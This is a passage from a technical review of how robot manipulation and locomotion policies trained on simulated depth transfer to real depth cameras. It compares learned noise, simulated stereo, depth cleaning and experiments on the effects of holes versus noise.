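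The gain depended on the object. The clean-depth policy already picked up a matte tennis ball ten times out of ten. With a golden metal ball, successes rose from three to ten. The metal ball also slips away if the gripper is slightly off centre, so part of the difference between the two balls may come from mechanics.

Zhang and colleagues tested the simulation's components on a related problem, estimating an object's position and orientation from real depth images. They trained three algorithms on simulated depth and counted how often the estimates were within 10 degrees and 10 mm of the true values.

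- Leaving out the infrared sensor noise cost each algorithm only about two percentage points. Most of the benefit must have come from the light simulation and the stereo matching.
- Ten times the measured noise was worse than none. The best of the three algorithms fell from 65% to 22%.
- Matched materials were a safe choice but not always a necessary one. One of three sets of random materials came within a point of the matched set for all three algorithms, while another cost one algorithm 20 points.

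The last result suggests that varying materials at random could replace some of the hour spent on each object, although one unlucky set of materials can make the results much worse.

### From physics to learned noise

Zhang and colleagues built their method into SAPIEN, an open robot simulator, and NVIDIA's software now also offers simulated stereo depth. Much of the later research has moved to learned noise instead. One practical reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that each camera's hardware and software have their own implementation details, which are hard to reproduce in a simulator. A learned model can copy the effects of those details without anyone having to specify them.

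Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealD²iff*, train diffusion models on the difference between real and clean depth. A first model learns the smooth part of this difference, such as a drift in scale or a bent surface, after a filter has removed the fine detail. It also marks the regions where its own result is probably poor. A second model then adds fine errors such as jitter and false readings from reflections, and its training gives the marked regions three times the weight of the rest. The final image is

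D = D_sim + Δ_coarse + Δ_fine.

This changes distances throughout the image but did no obvious harm, despite the finding that policies need the exact distances that grafting preserves. That may be because the models only add corrections to the simulator's depth and don't have to reconstruct every distance from a picture without scale.

Liang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy on four tasks, from picking up a cube to stacking cubes, with a Franka arm and a D435 camera. They ran 30 trials for each combination of policy and task. Policies trained on clean depth succeeded in 416 of 480 trials in simulation but only 144 of 480 on the real arm. With learned noise in training, real successes rose to 407. The policies trained on clean depth still succeeded in some real trials, perhaps because their observations also included colour.

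### Is random noise really useless?

Many policies trained with random noise have worked on real robots, so 0% is not the general result. One of them comes from *DextrAH-G* (Lum, Matak and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou and colleagues cite as the source of their noise. It controls an arm with a many-jointed hand, 23 motors in total, to pick up objects and drop them in a bin. The policy learned entirely in simulation, from depth images with random noise. On the real robot, with a D415, it succeeded in 87% of 256 attempts with 30 objects.

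Their recipe sets each pixel to zero with a probability of 0.3%, replaces another 0.3% with random distances between 0.5 and 1.3 m, and draws bars of up to 18 by 3 pixels to imitate cables and similar clutter. It also adds depth errors, some independent for each pixel and some shared by neighbouring pixels.

A real depth camera can lose the whole rim of an object at once. Setting each pixel to zero independently with probability 0.003 produces very few holes like that. In the 160 by 120 pixel images that Lum and colleagues used, about 58 of the 19,200 pixels become zero, scattered across the image. The chance that every pixel in a given three-by-three block becomes zero is 0.003⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻²³.

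So why did it work? The two systems differ in many ways apart from the noise:

- Lum and colleagues used a large hand that can close around an object. A two-finger gripper has to be in the right place before it closes.
- Their policy had a memory. They expected this to help when the hand hides the object, and it could bridge a badly measured frame in the same way.
- Their student practised in simulation while the teacher corrected it, over about six million frames. The student of Zhou and colleagues saw only about 1,200 recordings, all of them successful, and so had few chances to learn how to recover from a mistake.
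- The robot could try again after a missed grasp, and the attempt still counted as a success if no person had intervened.
- Lum and colleagues say that they sometimes trained several policies from different random starting points, tried them on the real robot and kept the best.

The 87% shows that a policy trained with this recipe can transfer. The paper does not report a real test of the same policy without noise, so it's unclear how much the noise contributed.

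Results from other experiments are mixed. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise and randomly zeroed pixels to the training images of all their policies, including the one trained on "clean" depth. That policy's 49 successes in 80 attempts on difficult objects are therefore a result for random noise. When Liang and colleagues compared methods for stacking cubes, real-world success was 25% with clean depth, 52% with Gaussian noise, 58% with smoother random patterns and 92% with their own learned noise. The 92% is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, in which none of the four policies stacked the cubes in more than 24 of 30 trials (80%). The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

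By contrast, *StereoEngine* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0% success rate on every real task for two-armed policies trained on the simulator's point clouds (depth images converted into sets of 3D points), even with 4 mm of Gaussian noise. Its own method avoids the depth sensor by training the policy directly on stereo images. The method reduces the simulated scene to outlines, and a video generator turns them into a realistic image for each of two cameras.

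Random noise often helps, but it can't be relied on when the real images have large holes and the gripper needs precision. The zero in *DiffuDepGrasp* is also a weak basis for comparing noise with no noise, because both policies failed completely and a small benefit wouldn't have shown up. Zhou and colleagues describe their version only as procedural random noise and don't give its settings. If they copied the original numbers, a bar three pixels wide would have covered a much smaller part of their larger images.

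### Cleaning the real image instead

Liu and colleagues train the policy on perfect simulated depth, with no added noise, and try to make the real depth look the same. They do this with networks they call camera depth models. Each one takes the colour image and the raw depth image from a particular type of camera and returns a complete depth image in metres. When the robot runs, the network sits between the camera and the policy.

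To learn this, the network needs pairs of raw and correct depth images. Correct depth is very hard to measure in a real kitchen, but a simulator provides it directly. The simulator doesn't provide the matching raw image, so Liu and colleagues had to create it by making the simulated depth worse. Zhou and colleagues also degraded simulated depth, but they used it to train the policy instead of a cleaning network.

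They began by mounting seven depth cameras on one frame and recording more than 170,000 pairs of colour and depth images in places such as kitchens, offices and shops. From these recordings they trained two noise models for each camera:

- The hole model looks at a colour image and predicts, for each pixel, whether the camera would fail to return a distance. It learned from the zeros in the recorded depth images.
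- The value model looks at the same colour image and predicts the depth image that the camera would produce, with its typical blur and distortions. It started from Depth Anything V2, which normally produces clean depth.

To create a training image, they ran both models on the colour image of a simulated scene, converted the value model's output to metres, and set every pixel to zero where the hole model predicted a hole:

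D_noisy = μ(V(I)) × [H(I) < 0.5].

Here, I is the colour image, V the value model, H the predicted probability of a hole and μ the conversion to metres. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

They ran into the same problem that grafting solves. The value model produced convincing distortions but often got the scale wrong, and a cleaning network trained on such images would learn to ignore the camera's distances. Their answer was a guided filter. Within each small window of the image, it stretches and shifts the noisy depth by

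bᵢ = x gᵢ + y,

where gᵢ is the noisy depth at pixel i, bᵢ is the result, and x and y are the two numbers that bring the window closest to the true depth. The shape of the distortion survives, while the distances stay close to the correct ones. A larger window keeps more of the distortion, and Liu and colleagues varied its size at random. They added fine-grained noise by hand-written rules, because neither model captured it well. In the end they had more than 280,000 simulated images for training.

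### Bowls, forks and a glass door

The robot test used a UR5 arm and a single camera, and the policies received only depth as input. In the kitchen task, the arm had to put a bowl into a microwave and close its glass door, which appears as a hole in the raw depth. In the canteen task, it had to put a fork in a box, tip the rubbish off a plate and then put the plate in the box. The fork is so thin and shiny that it is missing from the raw depth.

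Liu and colleagues tested two cameras, the D435 and the time-of-flight RealSense L515. They also tried PromptDA and PriorDA, two general-purpose networks that improve rough depth using a colour image. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot completed the whole task.

| Depth given to the policy | Kitchen, D435 | Canteen, D435 | Kitchen, L515 | Canteen, L515 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
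| Exact, in simulation | 30/50 | 21/50 | 32/50 | 20/50 |
| Raw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Cleaned by PromptDA | 0/30 | 1/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Cleaned by PriorDA | 7/30 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 3/30 |
| Cleaned by the D435 model | 26/30 | 14/30 | 9/30 | 9/30 |
| Cleaned by the L515 model | 14/30 | 0/30 | 18/30 | 22/30 |

The arm never even picked up the bowl or the fork when it used raw depth. When it used the model made for its camera, its success rate matched or exceeded the rate in simulation. The real-world test was probably easier than the simulated one, because the simulated objects appeared over a wider range of positions.

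In the canteen task with the D435 and its own model, the arm picked up the fork in all 30 trials but the plate in only 15. The network had to infer the fork from colour alone, so the cleaned depth image still showed it inaccurately, but evidently well enough for the arm to grasp it.

A smaller experiment suggests that dependence on simulation only partly explains the zeros. Liu and colleagues also trained policies without a simulator, on 50 real demonstrations per task. One policy trained and ran on raw D435 depth, the other on cleaned depth. With raw depth, the robot never picked up a tube of toothpaste in 15 trials, and it stacked two bowls in 3 of 15. With cleaned depth, it put the toothpaste into a cup in 6 of 15 trials and stacked the bowls in 9 of 15.

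The first policy had trained on the same kind of image it received, so the holes can't have been new to it. Either the raw depth lacked information the task required, or 50 demonstrations were too few for the policy to learn to extract it. The cleaned depth contains extra information because the network that cleans it also uses the colour image. Missing information must also limit the simulation-trained policy on the fork, since no amount of realistic noise in training would help a depth-only policy detect something its camera doesn't measure.

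### Good depth scores and bad grasps

Liu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of their models on Hammer, a collection of real images with known depth. On images from a D435, the average error was 5.5 cm for raw depth, 2.6 cm for the model made for that camera, and 1.8 cm for the model made for a different camera, the L515.

The order was reversed on the robot, which used a D435. The D435 model completed the kitchen task in 26 of 30 trials and the canteen task in 14 of 30, while the L515 model completed the kitchen task in 14 and the canteen task in none. In the canteen task, the arm picked up the fork in all 30 trials with either model, but it never picked up the plate with the L515 model.

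Liu and colleagues report the reversal without explaining it. One possible reason is that the benchmark averages over the whole image, whereas the grasp depends on a few pixels at the rim of a thin plate. A model can improve the depth of the walls and table and still flatten the plate into the surface below it. Another possible reason is that the benchmark uses separate still images from other scenes, while the robot needs usable depth throughout a long movement. A team that chose its cleaning model by the benchmark would have chosen the one that worked worse on the robot.

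Cleaning the depth images can also make results worse. In an earlier test, Zhang and colleagues used two networks designed to complete the depth of transparent objects, and passed the results to pose-estimation algorithms trained on clean depth. One algorithm had found the correct pose in 13.7% of the raw images. After cleaning, this fell to 1.7% with one network and 0% with the other. The same algorithm reached 63.4% on raw images when it was trained on simulated stereo depth instead. The objects and scenes were unlike the completion networks' training data, and the networks may have added false surfaces.

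A camera depth model can also fail when the raw depth is wrong over a large area and the colour image offers few clues, and the error then reaches the policy. Liu and colleagues show a case in which the L515 failed on a metal surface and the model kept the resulting hole.

### What a delay of 0.15 seconds costs

A camera depth model takes 0.151 seconds to clean each image on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, so the policy receives at most six or seven new images a second. PriorDA takes about as long, and PromptDA takes 0.188 seconds. Liu and colleagues expect that lower numerical precision and other engineering would make their models faster.

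The delay matters little, if at all, for a bowl sitting on a table. But an object moving at 20 cm a second travels 3 cm before the policy receives its position, which is enough for a two-finger gripper to miss. The policies of Zhou and colleagues and of Lum and colleagues choose 10 and 15 actions a second, respectively, from raw depth. Neither could keep that pace if it had to wait for a newly cleaned image before each action.

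Another option is to ignore the camera's depth image and compute a new one from its two pictures with a learned stereo network. *Point Bridge* (2026) reports that one such network handles reflective surfaces well but processes only 5 images a second. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) uses a faster, lightweight network on a legged robot whose policy was trained on clean depth. Most walking robots still rely on adding simple noise to the depth images during training.

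### Degrade the simulation or restore reality?

No experiment here compares the best version of each approach on the same task. Zhou and colleagues compared learned noise with hole filling, but they filled the holes with a simple routine rather than a trained network. Liu and colleagues compared their models with other cleaning methods, but not with a policy trained on realistic noise. The success rates in the following table come from different robots, objects and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

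| | Learned noise in training | Simulated stereo camera | Cleaning the real depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 95.7% in single-object grasping (Zhou and colleagues); 407 of 480 trials (Liang and colleagues) | 77 of 80 grasps (Zhang and colleagues) | 26 of 30 and 14 of 30 on two long tasks with a D435 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Extra delay on the robot | None | None | About 0.15 s per image |
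| Real data needed | 80 recordings for one camera, or large public datasets | Pictures of each object, plus the camera's dot pattern and noise | More than 17,000 images per camera, unless a finished model exists |
| With a new type of camera | New noise model, then retrain the policy | New camera settings, then retrain the policy | New cleaning model; the policy can stay if the view is the same |

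Liu and colleagues regard added noise as a last resort because it can destroy the fine geometry that precise manipulation depends on. The drop to 58% without grafting supports this concern, but grafting avoids most of that loss. Liang and colleagues object that cleaning still leaves the policy training in an idealized environment, so it is never trained on the errors that remain after cleaning. The canteen task with the wrong cleaning model looks like an example of this.

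The choice between training on realistic holes and cleaning the depth image probably depends most on whether the object appears in the raw depth at all. If it does, as with fruit on a table, training on realistic holes is simpler and adds no delay. If the depth camera can't see the object, as with the fork, the missing information has to come from another source, and cleaning takes it from the colour image. A policy that receives colour directly could learn to do the same, but it would also have to cope with the difference between rendered and real colours.

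Cleaning models and learned noise both have the problem of depending on one camera. The cross-tests show that a cleaning model for the wrong camera can cut successes by half or more. Learned noise has the same weakness in principle, since a generator trained on D455 recordings reproduces the D455's holes, but Zhou and colleagues tested only that camera. Closely related cameras may be able to share a model. Liu and colleagues found that their D435 model also gave good-looking results on the D415 and D455, though they judged this by eye and not on a robot.

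The two approaches could also be combined by degrading simulated depth with the noise model, cleaning it with the camera depth model and training the policy on the result. The policy would then learn to handle the cleaning network's mistakes before it ran on the robot. Using Depth Anything V2 in both simulation and reality follows the same logic, and with that method the real arm's success rate came within about 5 points of its rate in simulation. None of these papers tests the idea with a camera depth model.

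## Is it noise or missing depth that does the damage?

For robot arms, missing depth seems to cause most of the damage. The depth-only policies that fell to 0% on real arms suggested this, but a real camera produces both noise and holes where depth is missing, and an experimenter can't remove just one. Rasool and colleagues therefore measured both faults on a real camera and reproduced them one at a time in a simulator. Noise far above the camera's level did little harm, but holes at the camera's normal rate removed any measurable advantage of having depth.

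### Measuring one camera's faults

Rasool and colleagues recorded 706 episodes of a person steering a Franka arm through tasks such as stacking, pushing and opening drawers. The arm's wrist camera was a RealSense D405, a short-range stereo camera with a baseline of only 18 mm. A D435 recorded from a fixed position.

To measure noise, they chose a 6 by 6 cm patch of the table, fitted a plane to the camera's readings in each frame, and calculated the typical distance of the readings from that plane. The wrist camera's noise rose from 0.17 mm at a distance of 12.5 cm to 2.71 mm at 62.5 cm. The fitted curve is

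σ(d) = 0.35 × (d / 20 cm)^1.79 mm,

which is close to the square law that stereo geometry predicts. Because the plane is fitted anew in each frame, an error that shifts the whole patch by a centimetre would not show up in this measurement at all.

The wrist camera left holes (pixels with no distance reading) in 17.5% of the image at the closest range, 22.1% at the worst intermediate range and 3.4% at the farthest. At the distances typical of the simulated robot, the fitted model gives 0.19 mm of noise and 16.4% holes for the wrist camera, compared with 2.86 mm and 2.1% for the fixed camera. The wrist camera has about one-fifteenth of the noise but about 8 times as many holes.

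### One fault at a time

The simulated arm had the same two viewpoints, with images of 128 by 128 pixels. To add noise, Rasool and colleagues gave each pixel its own random error, whose size depended on distance. To add holes, they divided the image into 256 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and deleted each block with a probability equal to the hole rate, choosing new blocks in every frame. At the measured rate, about 41 blocks are missing from each frame. The key comparison is between depth with both noise and holes, and depth with identical noise but no holes.

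The policies used ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), an imitation-learning method that predicts a short sequence of actions at once. Each policy received colour, depth and a validity mask from both cameras. A small network processed the depth and mask, and its output was combined with the features of the colour image. The experiments compared three encoders, the networks that turn the colour image into features: ResNet-18, trained from scratch; DINOv2, pretrained on ordinary pictures; and MoGe-2, which starts from DINOv2 and is trained further to estimate 3D shape.

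The two main tasks were PickCube, in which the arm picks up a cube, and StackCube, in which it puts one cube on another. StackCube used only ResNet-18. Each combination of encoder and depth condition had eight training runs with different random seeds, and each policy faced the same 200 test episodes. The statistics treat each training run as one independent observation. This is stricter than treating all 1,600 episodes as independent, since a lucky run affects all 200 of its episodes.

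### Benefit, reliance and the trouble with a blank image

Rasool and colleagues define two measures, both averaged over the eight seeds:

benefit = success with depth − success of a colour-only policy

reliance = success with depth − success of the same policy when its depth is blanked

A policy can rely heavily on depth and still gain no benefit from it. Measuring the benefit means comparing two policies trained separately, with and without depth, while measuring reliance means comparing one trained policy's performance before and after changes to its depth input.

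They blanked the depth by setting every pixel to the camera's median distance in that frame and marking it valid. The table shows the PickCube results for policies trained on noisy depth without holes. The success rates are calculated from the baselines and differences in the paper.

| Input | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only policy | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Depth policy, correct depth | 57.8% | 86.1% | 79.0% |
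| Same depth policy, blank depth | 17.4% | 51.2% | 27.2% |
| Same depth policy, depth from another scene | 49.7% | 56.3% | 45.8% |

Adding depth from MoGe-2 raised the policy's score from 69% with colour alone to 79%, but blanking the depth image lowered it to 27%. If the policy had only lost some useful information, it might have fallen back to 69%. The further 42-point drop probably happened in large part because a perfectly flat depth image was unlike anything in the policy's training.

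Depth from another scene is a better test because it looks normal. Rasool and colleagues took depth from a random moment in a different demonstration and gave it the same kind of corruption the policy had trained on. They call the resulting drop in performance "scene reliance". The ResNet-18 policy did about as well with false depth as a policy with no depth, so it can't have used much of the geometry. The policies with the two pretrained encoders fell far below their colour-only baselines, so the false depth misled them.

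This test isn't perfect either. The swapped depth contradicts the colour image, and that conflict is also new to the policy.

### Noise left the benefit, holes removed it

| Benefit over colour only, in points | PickCube, ResNet-18 | PickCube, DINOv2 | PickCube, MoGe-2 | StackCube, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact depth | +8.2 | +8.6 | +8.8 | +17.1 |
| Measured noise, no holes | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +19.3 |
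| 20 times the noise, no holes | +11.0 | +7.3 | +5.6 | Not reported |
| Measured noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +6.4 |

At 20 times the measured noise, the wrist camera's depth was off by about 4.5 mm, and most of the benefit remained. At 100 times, the error was 22 mm and no benefit was statistically significant, although the policies still relied on depth.

Averaging probably explains much of this tolerance. If 64 neighbouring pixels each have an independent error of 4.5 mm, their mean has an error of 4.5 / √64, or about 0.56 mm. A network that pools over an 8 by 8 block can therefore recover the distance to a surface quite well.

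Adding holes to the same noisy depth lowered performance by 8.1 to 12.9 points, and all four differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Putting holes only in the wrist camera's images did about as much harm as putting them in both cameras' images, so the damage came from the wrist camera, which is the more precise of the two.

The loss from holes is better established than the gain from depth. None of the three PickCube gains from exact depth is significant on its own. Rasool and colleagues also trained policies with a constant in place of the depth image, which keeps the additional network but removes the depth information. On StackCube, the constant still raised success by 9.1 points over colour alone, about half of the gain from exact depth. With ResNet-18 on PickCube, it lowered success by 7.1 points, for reasons they could not explain. The additional network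 does not confound the comparison between depth with and without holes, because both policies have the same network.

### A few missing blocks are enough

Policies trained with holes at the measured rate hardly used depth. When they received depth from another scene, their success changed by between −2.4 and +0.4 points.

A low hole rate is enough to produce this effect. Scene reliance fell to half its hole-free value at 0.9% holes for ResNet-18 (two or three blocks out of 256), 1.9% for DINOv2 and 6.1% for MoGe-2. The uncertainty is considerable, with the interval for ResNet-18 running from 0.4% to 7.6%.

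Lost information can't explain that, since about 99% of the depth image was still there. In the toy weighting example, the best policy weights each cue by its accuracy. By that standard, these policies should have kept using depth, which was still a good cue, but they stopped because of a small defect in it.

### What the validity mask does

A hole sets a pixel's depth value to zero and marks the pixel as missing in the validity mask. To find out which change matters, Rasool and colleagues trained policies on the same sensor depth under four conditions. They either left the holes empty or filled them with the nearest valid distance, and the mask either marked the holes correctly or marked every pixel as valid.

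| Condition in training and testing | Reliance: ResNet-18 / DINOv2 / MoGe-2 | Benefit over colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, correct mask | 5 / 3 / 18 | None measurable |
| Filled, correct mask | 5 / 4 / 23 | None measurable |
| Empty, all marked valid | 16 / 23 / 57 | None measurable |
| Filled, all marked valid | 40 / 34 / 53 | +7.1 / +7.4 / +10.6 |
| Never had holes | 40 / 35 / 52 | +9.9 / +9.9 / +10.0 |

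(The reliance figures for filled holes marked valid follow from averages in the paper.)

Filling the holes did not help while the mask still marked them as invalid. Marking unfilled holes as valid made the policies use depth again, but the depth was now wrong, with a sixth of the wrist image showing a surface at zero distance. Most of the benefit returned only when the holes were filled with plausible values and the mask marked every pixel as valid.

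This result is awkward because a correct mask gives the policy strictly more information. In principle, a network could learn to use depth where the mask marks it as real and colour elsewhere. Rasool and colleagues suggest that marking the input as incomplete in every frame leads the network to ignore depth altogether, but they did not examine the network's internals.

The scale of the inputs may be part of the reason, though this is a conjecture. The wrist camera's depth is normalized over a range of 0 to 2 m. If that range maps to values from 0 to 1, a surface at the typical 14 cm has the value 0.07. An empty hole then changes the depth channel by 0.07 but the mask channel by 1. The mask's random pattern of blocks is therefore by far the strongest signal entering the depth branch, and it is unrelated to the right action. The policy can easily suppress it by turning down the whole branch,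 which raises the training loss little if colour already solves most of the task. Training with the mask scaled down to a similar size would be a simple test of this.

### When the holes appear only on the robot

So far, each policy had the same kind of depth in training and testing. A policy trained in a simulator usually gets complete depth there, and its input first has holes when it runs on the robot. To imitate this, Rasool and colleagues tested the policies trained without holes on depth with holes, which were correctly marked in the mask.

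| Change in success, in points | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% holes, compared with no holes | −3.6 | −6.4 | −10.1 |
| 2% holes, compared with no holes | −10.9 | −17.1 | −28.4 |
| 64% holes, compared with no holes | −16.8 | −24.1 | −39.0 |
| Camera's hole rate, compared with a colour-only policy | −4.1 | −14.2 | −27.1 |

The last row matters most in practice. At the camera's real hole rate, the MoGe-2 policy did 27.1 points worse than a policy trained without depth, and the DINOv2 policy did 14.2 points worse. The 4.1-point loss for ResNet-18 is not significant.

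The encoders that took the most scene information from depth also lost the most, as one would expect if the cause is dependence on complete depth. Unfamiliar input must also play a large part, because the MoGe-2 policy lost 10 points at a rate of 0.5%, when a typical image is missing only one or two blocks. Its mask had the same value at every pixel of every training frame, so training had not taught the network how to respond to a marked pixel.

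The experiment doesn't show whether the zero distances or the marks in the mask caused this damage. Filling the holes and marking them valid would remove both changes, and is the obvious thing to try on an existing policy. Zhou and colleagues had already found that filling holes let a depth-only policy on a real arm complete many grasps that would otherwise have failed.

Repairing the depth image after training doesn't help a policy that has learned to ignore depth. Rasool and colleagues gave complete depth images to policies trained on images with holes, in 26 cases. No change exceeded 4.1 points, and none was significant after statistical correction.

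### What the simulated faults leave out

All these policies were ACT policies, run in simulation with a single wrist camera model. In a third task, pushing an object across a table, the policies didn't use depth or benefit from it, so the findings concern tasks where depth helps. Rasool and colleagues expect the same effect in large pretrained models that take images and instructions and output actions, but did not train one.

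The noise was independent at every pixel. A badly calibrated camera shifts a whole surface at once, so the results don't show that poor calibration is harmless.

The holes were mostly random blocks that moved in every frame. With this pattern, an object that fills four blocks disappears completely in about 0.07% of frames (0.161⁴) and is usually back in the next one. In real depth images, a shiny object can be missing for the whole attempt. *UA-Depth* (2026), a paper on restoring depth images for manipulation, measures missing depth on the objects alone. Depth is missing for 12.1% of object pixels in its training data, but for 22.9%, 26.8% and 46.8% in three of its test sets. A single hole rate for the whole image is a poor measure of whether the camera can see the object the robot has to grasp.

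Rasool and colleagues also tested a more realistic pattern, with holes placed where the real camera tends to have them. Success changed by at most 2.2 points compared with random holes. But they ran this comparison at the full hole rate, where the policies were not using depth anyway, so the position of the holes was unlikely to make a difference.

Random holes may also make hole filling look more effective than it is, because a small gap in a table is much easier to fill correctly than a missing fork.

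The simulated wrist camera was closer to its surroundings than the real one (a median of 14 cm away, compared with 29 cm), and the real camera leaves fewer holes at greater distances. But even at the far end of the real camera's working range, the hole rate is about 6%, which is enough to halve scene reliance for ResNet-18 and DINOv2 and roughly enough to do so for MoGe-2.

### Do other experiments agree?

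Few studies vary noise and missing depth separately. *GeoHAT* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did so by corrupting the depth input to trained policies for a simulated mobile robot that sets a table. One policy encoded depth with Depth Anything V2 and added the result to the colour features. It lost 3.2 points under the strongest noise and 8.6 points when half of the depth values were missing. Rasool and colleagues also found that missing depth did more damage than noise, by a larger margin.

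Their main policy hardly reacted to either fault, losing less than 2 points in every test. It divides the image into patches and computes, for each one,

fused feature = colour feature + γ × geometry feature,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on both features and on the share of valid depth pixels in the patch. The network can therefore turn depth down in one damaged patch and keep it everywhere else. So information about validity doesn't have to make a policy give up on depth. It may matter how the network receives that information.

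Another possible explanation for this robustness is that the policy makes little use of depth. The strongest noise had a magnitude of 500 mm. Averaging over the roughly 196 pixels in each patch would reduce independent errors to 36 mm, which is still large for grasping an apple, yet the policy lost under 2 points. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy with depth from another scene, which would have shown whether it relies on depth.

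Noise does more harm to some policies that convert depth into explicit 3D positions. *SpatialActor* (2025) randomly shifts points in the point clouds of RVT-2, a policy of this type, without removing any. Average success over 18 simulated tasks falls from 81.4% to 72.5% when a fifth of the points move, and to 57.0% when four fifths of them move twice as far. Success at inserting a peg falls most, from 40% to 6.7% at the lightest setting. The typical shift at that setting is 0.05, presumably in metres, more than ten times the 4.5 mm that left most of the benefit intact in the ACT experiments. The two results are therefore compatible, but the peg result suggests that tasks differ in how much error they tolerate.

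Much smaller errors can matter if the policy cannot average them out. *NoTVLA* (2025) describes a policy that uses a depth anchor, a reference distance that helps place its movements in space. Noise of up to 1 cm on this anchor reduced average success over seven tasks from 42% to 30%, and noise of up to 10 cm reduced it to 11%. An error in a shared reference is more like a calibration error than pixel noise.

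Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, report the sharpest drop, but they applied all faults together. A policy called 3D Diffuser Actor, trained on clean depth, fell from 81.3% to 15.0% at their highest setting. That setting put random holes in 0.5% of the image, removed half of the pixels at depth edges, added noise to the remaining distances, and gave some pixels the depth of a neighbouring position. Their software discards pixels with zero depth before building 3D positions, so the holes could not have appeared as false surfaces. Wrong distances near edges are therefore a plausible cause, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the missing edge pixels.

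The same paper includes a small test of depth repair on a real robot, which had to remove the lid of a petri dish. Cleaning the depth data with one of Liu and colleagues' camera depth models raised success from 15 to 18 of 30 trials for a basic policy, and from 20 to 23 for one designed to tolerate depth errors. Three extra successes in 30 could easily be chance, although both changes are in the expected direction.

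### Can a policy learn to live with holes?

Rasool and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose best policy trained on depth full of holes and still grasped reliably on a real arm. Differences in the inputs probably explain this conflict. Zhou and colleagues' policy had no colour image to use instead, so it had to learn to use incomplete depth. The holes in its depth data also followed the edges and materials of objects instead of appearing at random, which makes them easier to learn.

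*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) reports that a legged robot's success rate did not drop when points were missing or replaced with random false ones, even when more points were affected than in training. The robot sometimes did slightly better with fewer usable points, perhaps because it moved more cautiously.

A policy that receives both colour and depth can succeed after training on degraded depth either because it learned to read imperfect depth or because it learned to ignore depth and use colour. Liang and colleagues greatly improved real-world success by training such policies on learned depth noise, and either explanation could apply. A policy relying on colour could have worked on the robot because the colours and background in the simulator were similar to those in the laboratory. Running the same trained policies with depth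 from another scene would distinguish the two explanations.

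## Does simple simulated noise prepare walking and flying robots for real depth?

Simple noise has prepared many walking and flying robots well enough to work outdoors without training on real images. Besides adding random errors, the successful recipes remove whole patches of the simulated image and process the real image so that the two look alike. It is less clear how much the noise itself contributes. In one simulated test on a humanoid it made a very large difference, while a drone study found hardly any.

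### From exact depth to a coarse, blurred image

In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal D to cross boxes, gaps and rubble using four RealSense D435i depth cameras. Nine teacher policies, one per type of terrain, learned from exact maps of the ground's height. A single student policy then learned to imitate them from depth images, and reinforcement learning on the same kind of images improved it further.

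They considered it impractical to simulate the camera's stereo matching, so they degraded exact depth in a few cheap steps:

| Step in simulation | What it imitates or removes |
|---|---|
| Render only 48 by 32 pixels | Fine detail that would differ between simulated and real images |
| Cut depth off at 2 m, and treat anything under 0.15 m as empty | Imprecise distant readings, and missing readings very close to the camera |
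| Find sudden jumps in depth, then empty the pixels there or swap them with their neighbours | Failed stereo matches around the edges of objects |
| Cut out patches that change slowly | Holes on surfaces that the camera can't match |
| Empty the leftmost one to five columns | The strip that only one of the two lenses sees |
| Blur the whole image | Small differences that remain |

The patches come from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. The image gets a hole wherever the pattern's value exceeds a threshold. The pattern changes slowly, so each hole drifts and changes shape over many frames, much as a real one does when the robot walks past a shiny surface. By contrast, the random blocks that Rasool and colleagues used on a simulated arm jumped to new places in every frame.

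The blind strip is as wide as the disparity, because points that close to the left border of the left lens's picture fall outside the right lens's picture. An assumed field of view of 87 degrees gives a focal length of about 25 of these coarse pixels. With the D435's 50 mm baseline, the stereo formula then gives a strip one column wide for a surface 1.3 m away and five columns wide for one 25 cm away, which matches the range in the recipe.

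The robot's software cuts off the real depth in the same way as the simulated depth, shrinks the image to the same size and applies the same blur. The policy therefore never receives the sharp detail in which the real and simulated cameras differ most.

Rudin and colleagues tested the robot on piles of rubble at search-and-rescue training sites. It coped with tall grass, reflective surfaces and direct sunlight. They describe these runs but give no success rates, and they did not train a policy without the noise for comparison. The result therefore shows that the full method can work, but not which steps are necessary.

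### Random masks on a humanoid

In *VisualMimic* (Yin, Ze and colleagues, 2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid pushed and lifted boxes and dribbled a football using a D435i depth camera on its head. The team first tried to clean up the real depth images by smoothing them across neighbouring pixels and successive frames, but they still looked clearly different from simulated depth.

They therefore covered parts of the simulated images with rectangles. A fixed white mask in the bottom left corner had a 20% chance of appearing. Up to six more masks, each with a 10% chance, appeared at random places and were filled with white, black or grey. Each could measure up to 30 by 30 pixels, a quarter of the 80 by 45 image. If all the draws are independent, about 57% of images have at least one mask (1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁶).

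Yin and colleagues report that the real robot behaved unstably without the masks, but they give no measurements to support this. They did measure, in simulation, how much the policy depends on having depth images at all. In one minute, the student with depth moved the football 135 m on average, and a student trained without images moved it 1 m.

### Do drones need simulated stereo?

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) ran a standard stereo-matching program on pairs of rendered images to give the simulated depth realistic gaps and errors. They then trained a student policy on these depth images to imitate a planner that knew the exact scene.

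The drone made 56 real flights through forests, snowy mountain terrain, ruins and a hangar. In natural terrain, it never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s, and it completed 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and 60% at 10 m/s. The two failures at 7 m/s happened because the drone was turning fast and obstacles came into view late. At 10 m/s, most failures were near openings less than a metre wide. Even the planner often found no safe path at that speed, so depth noise is not an obvious cause.

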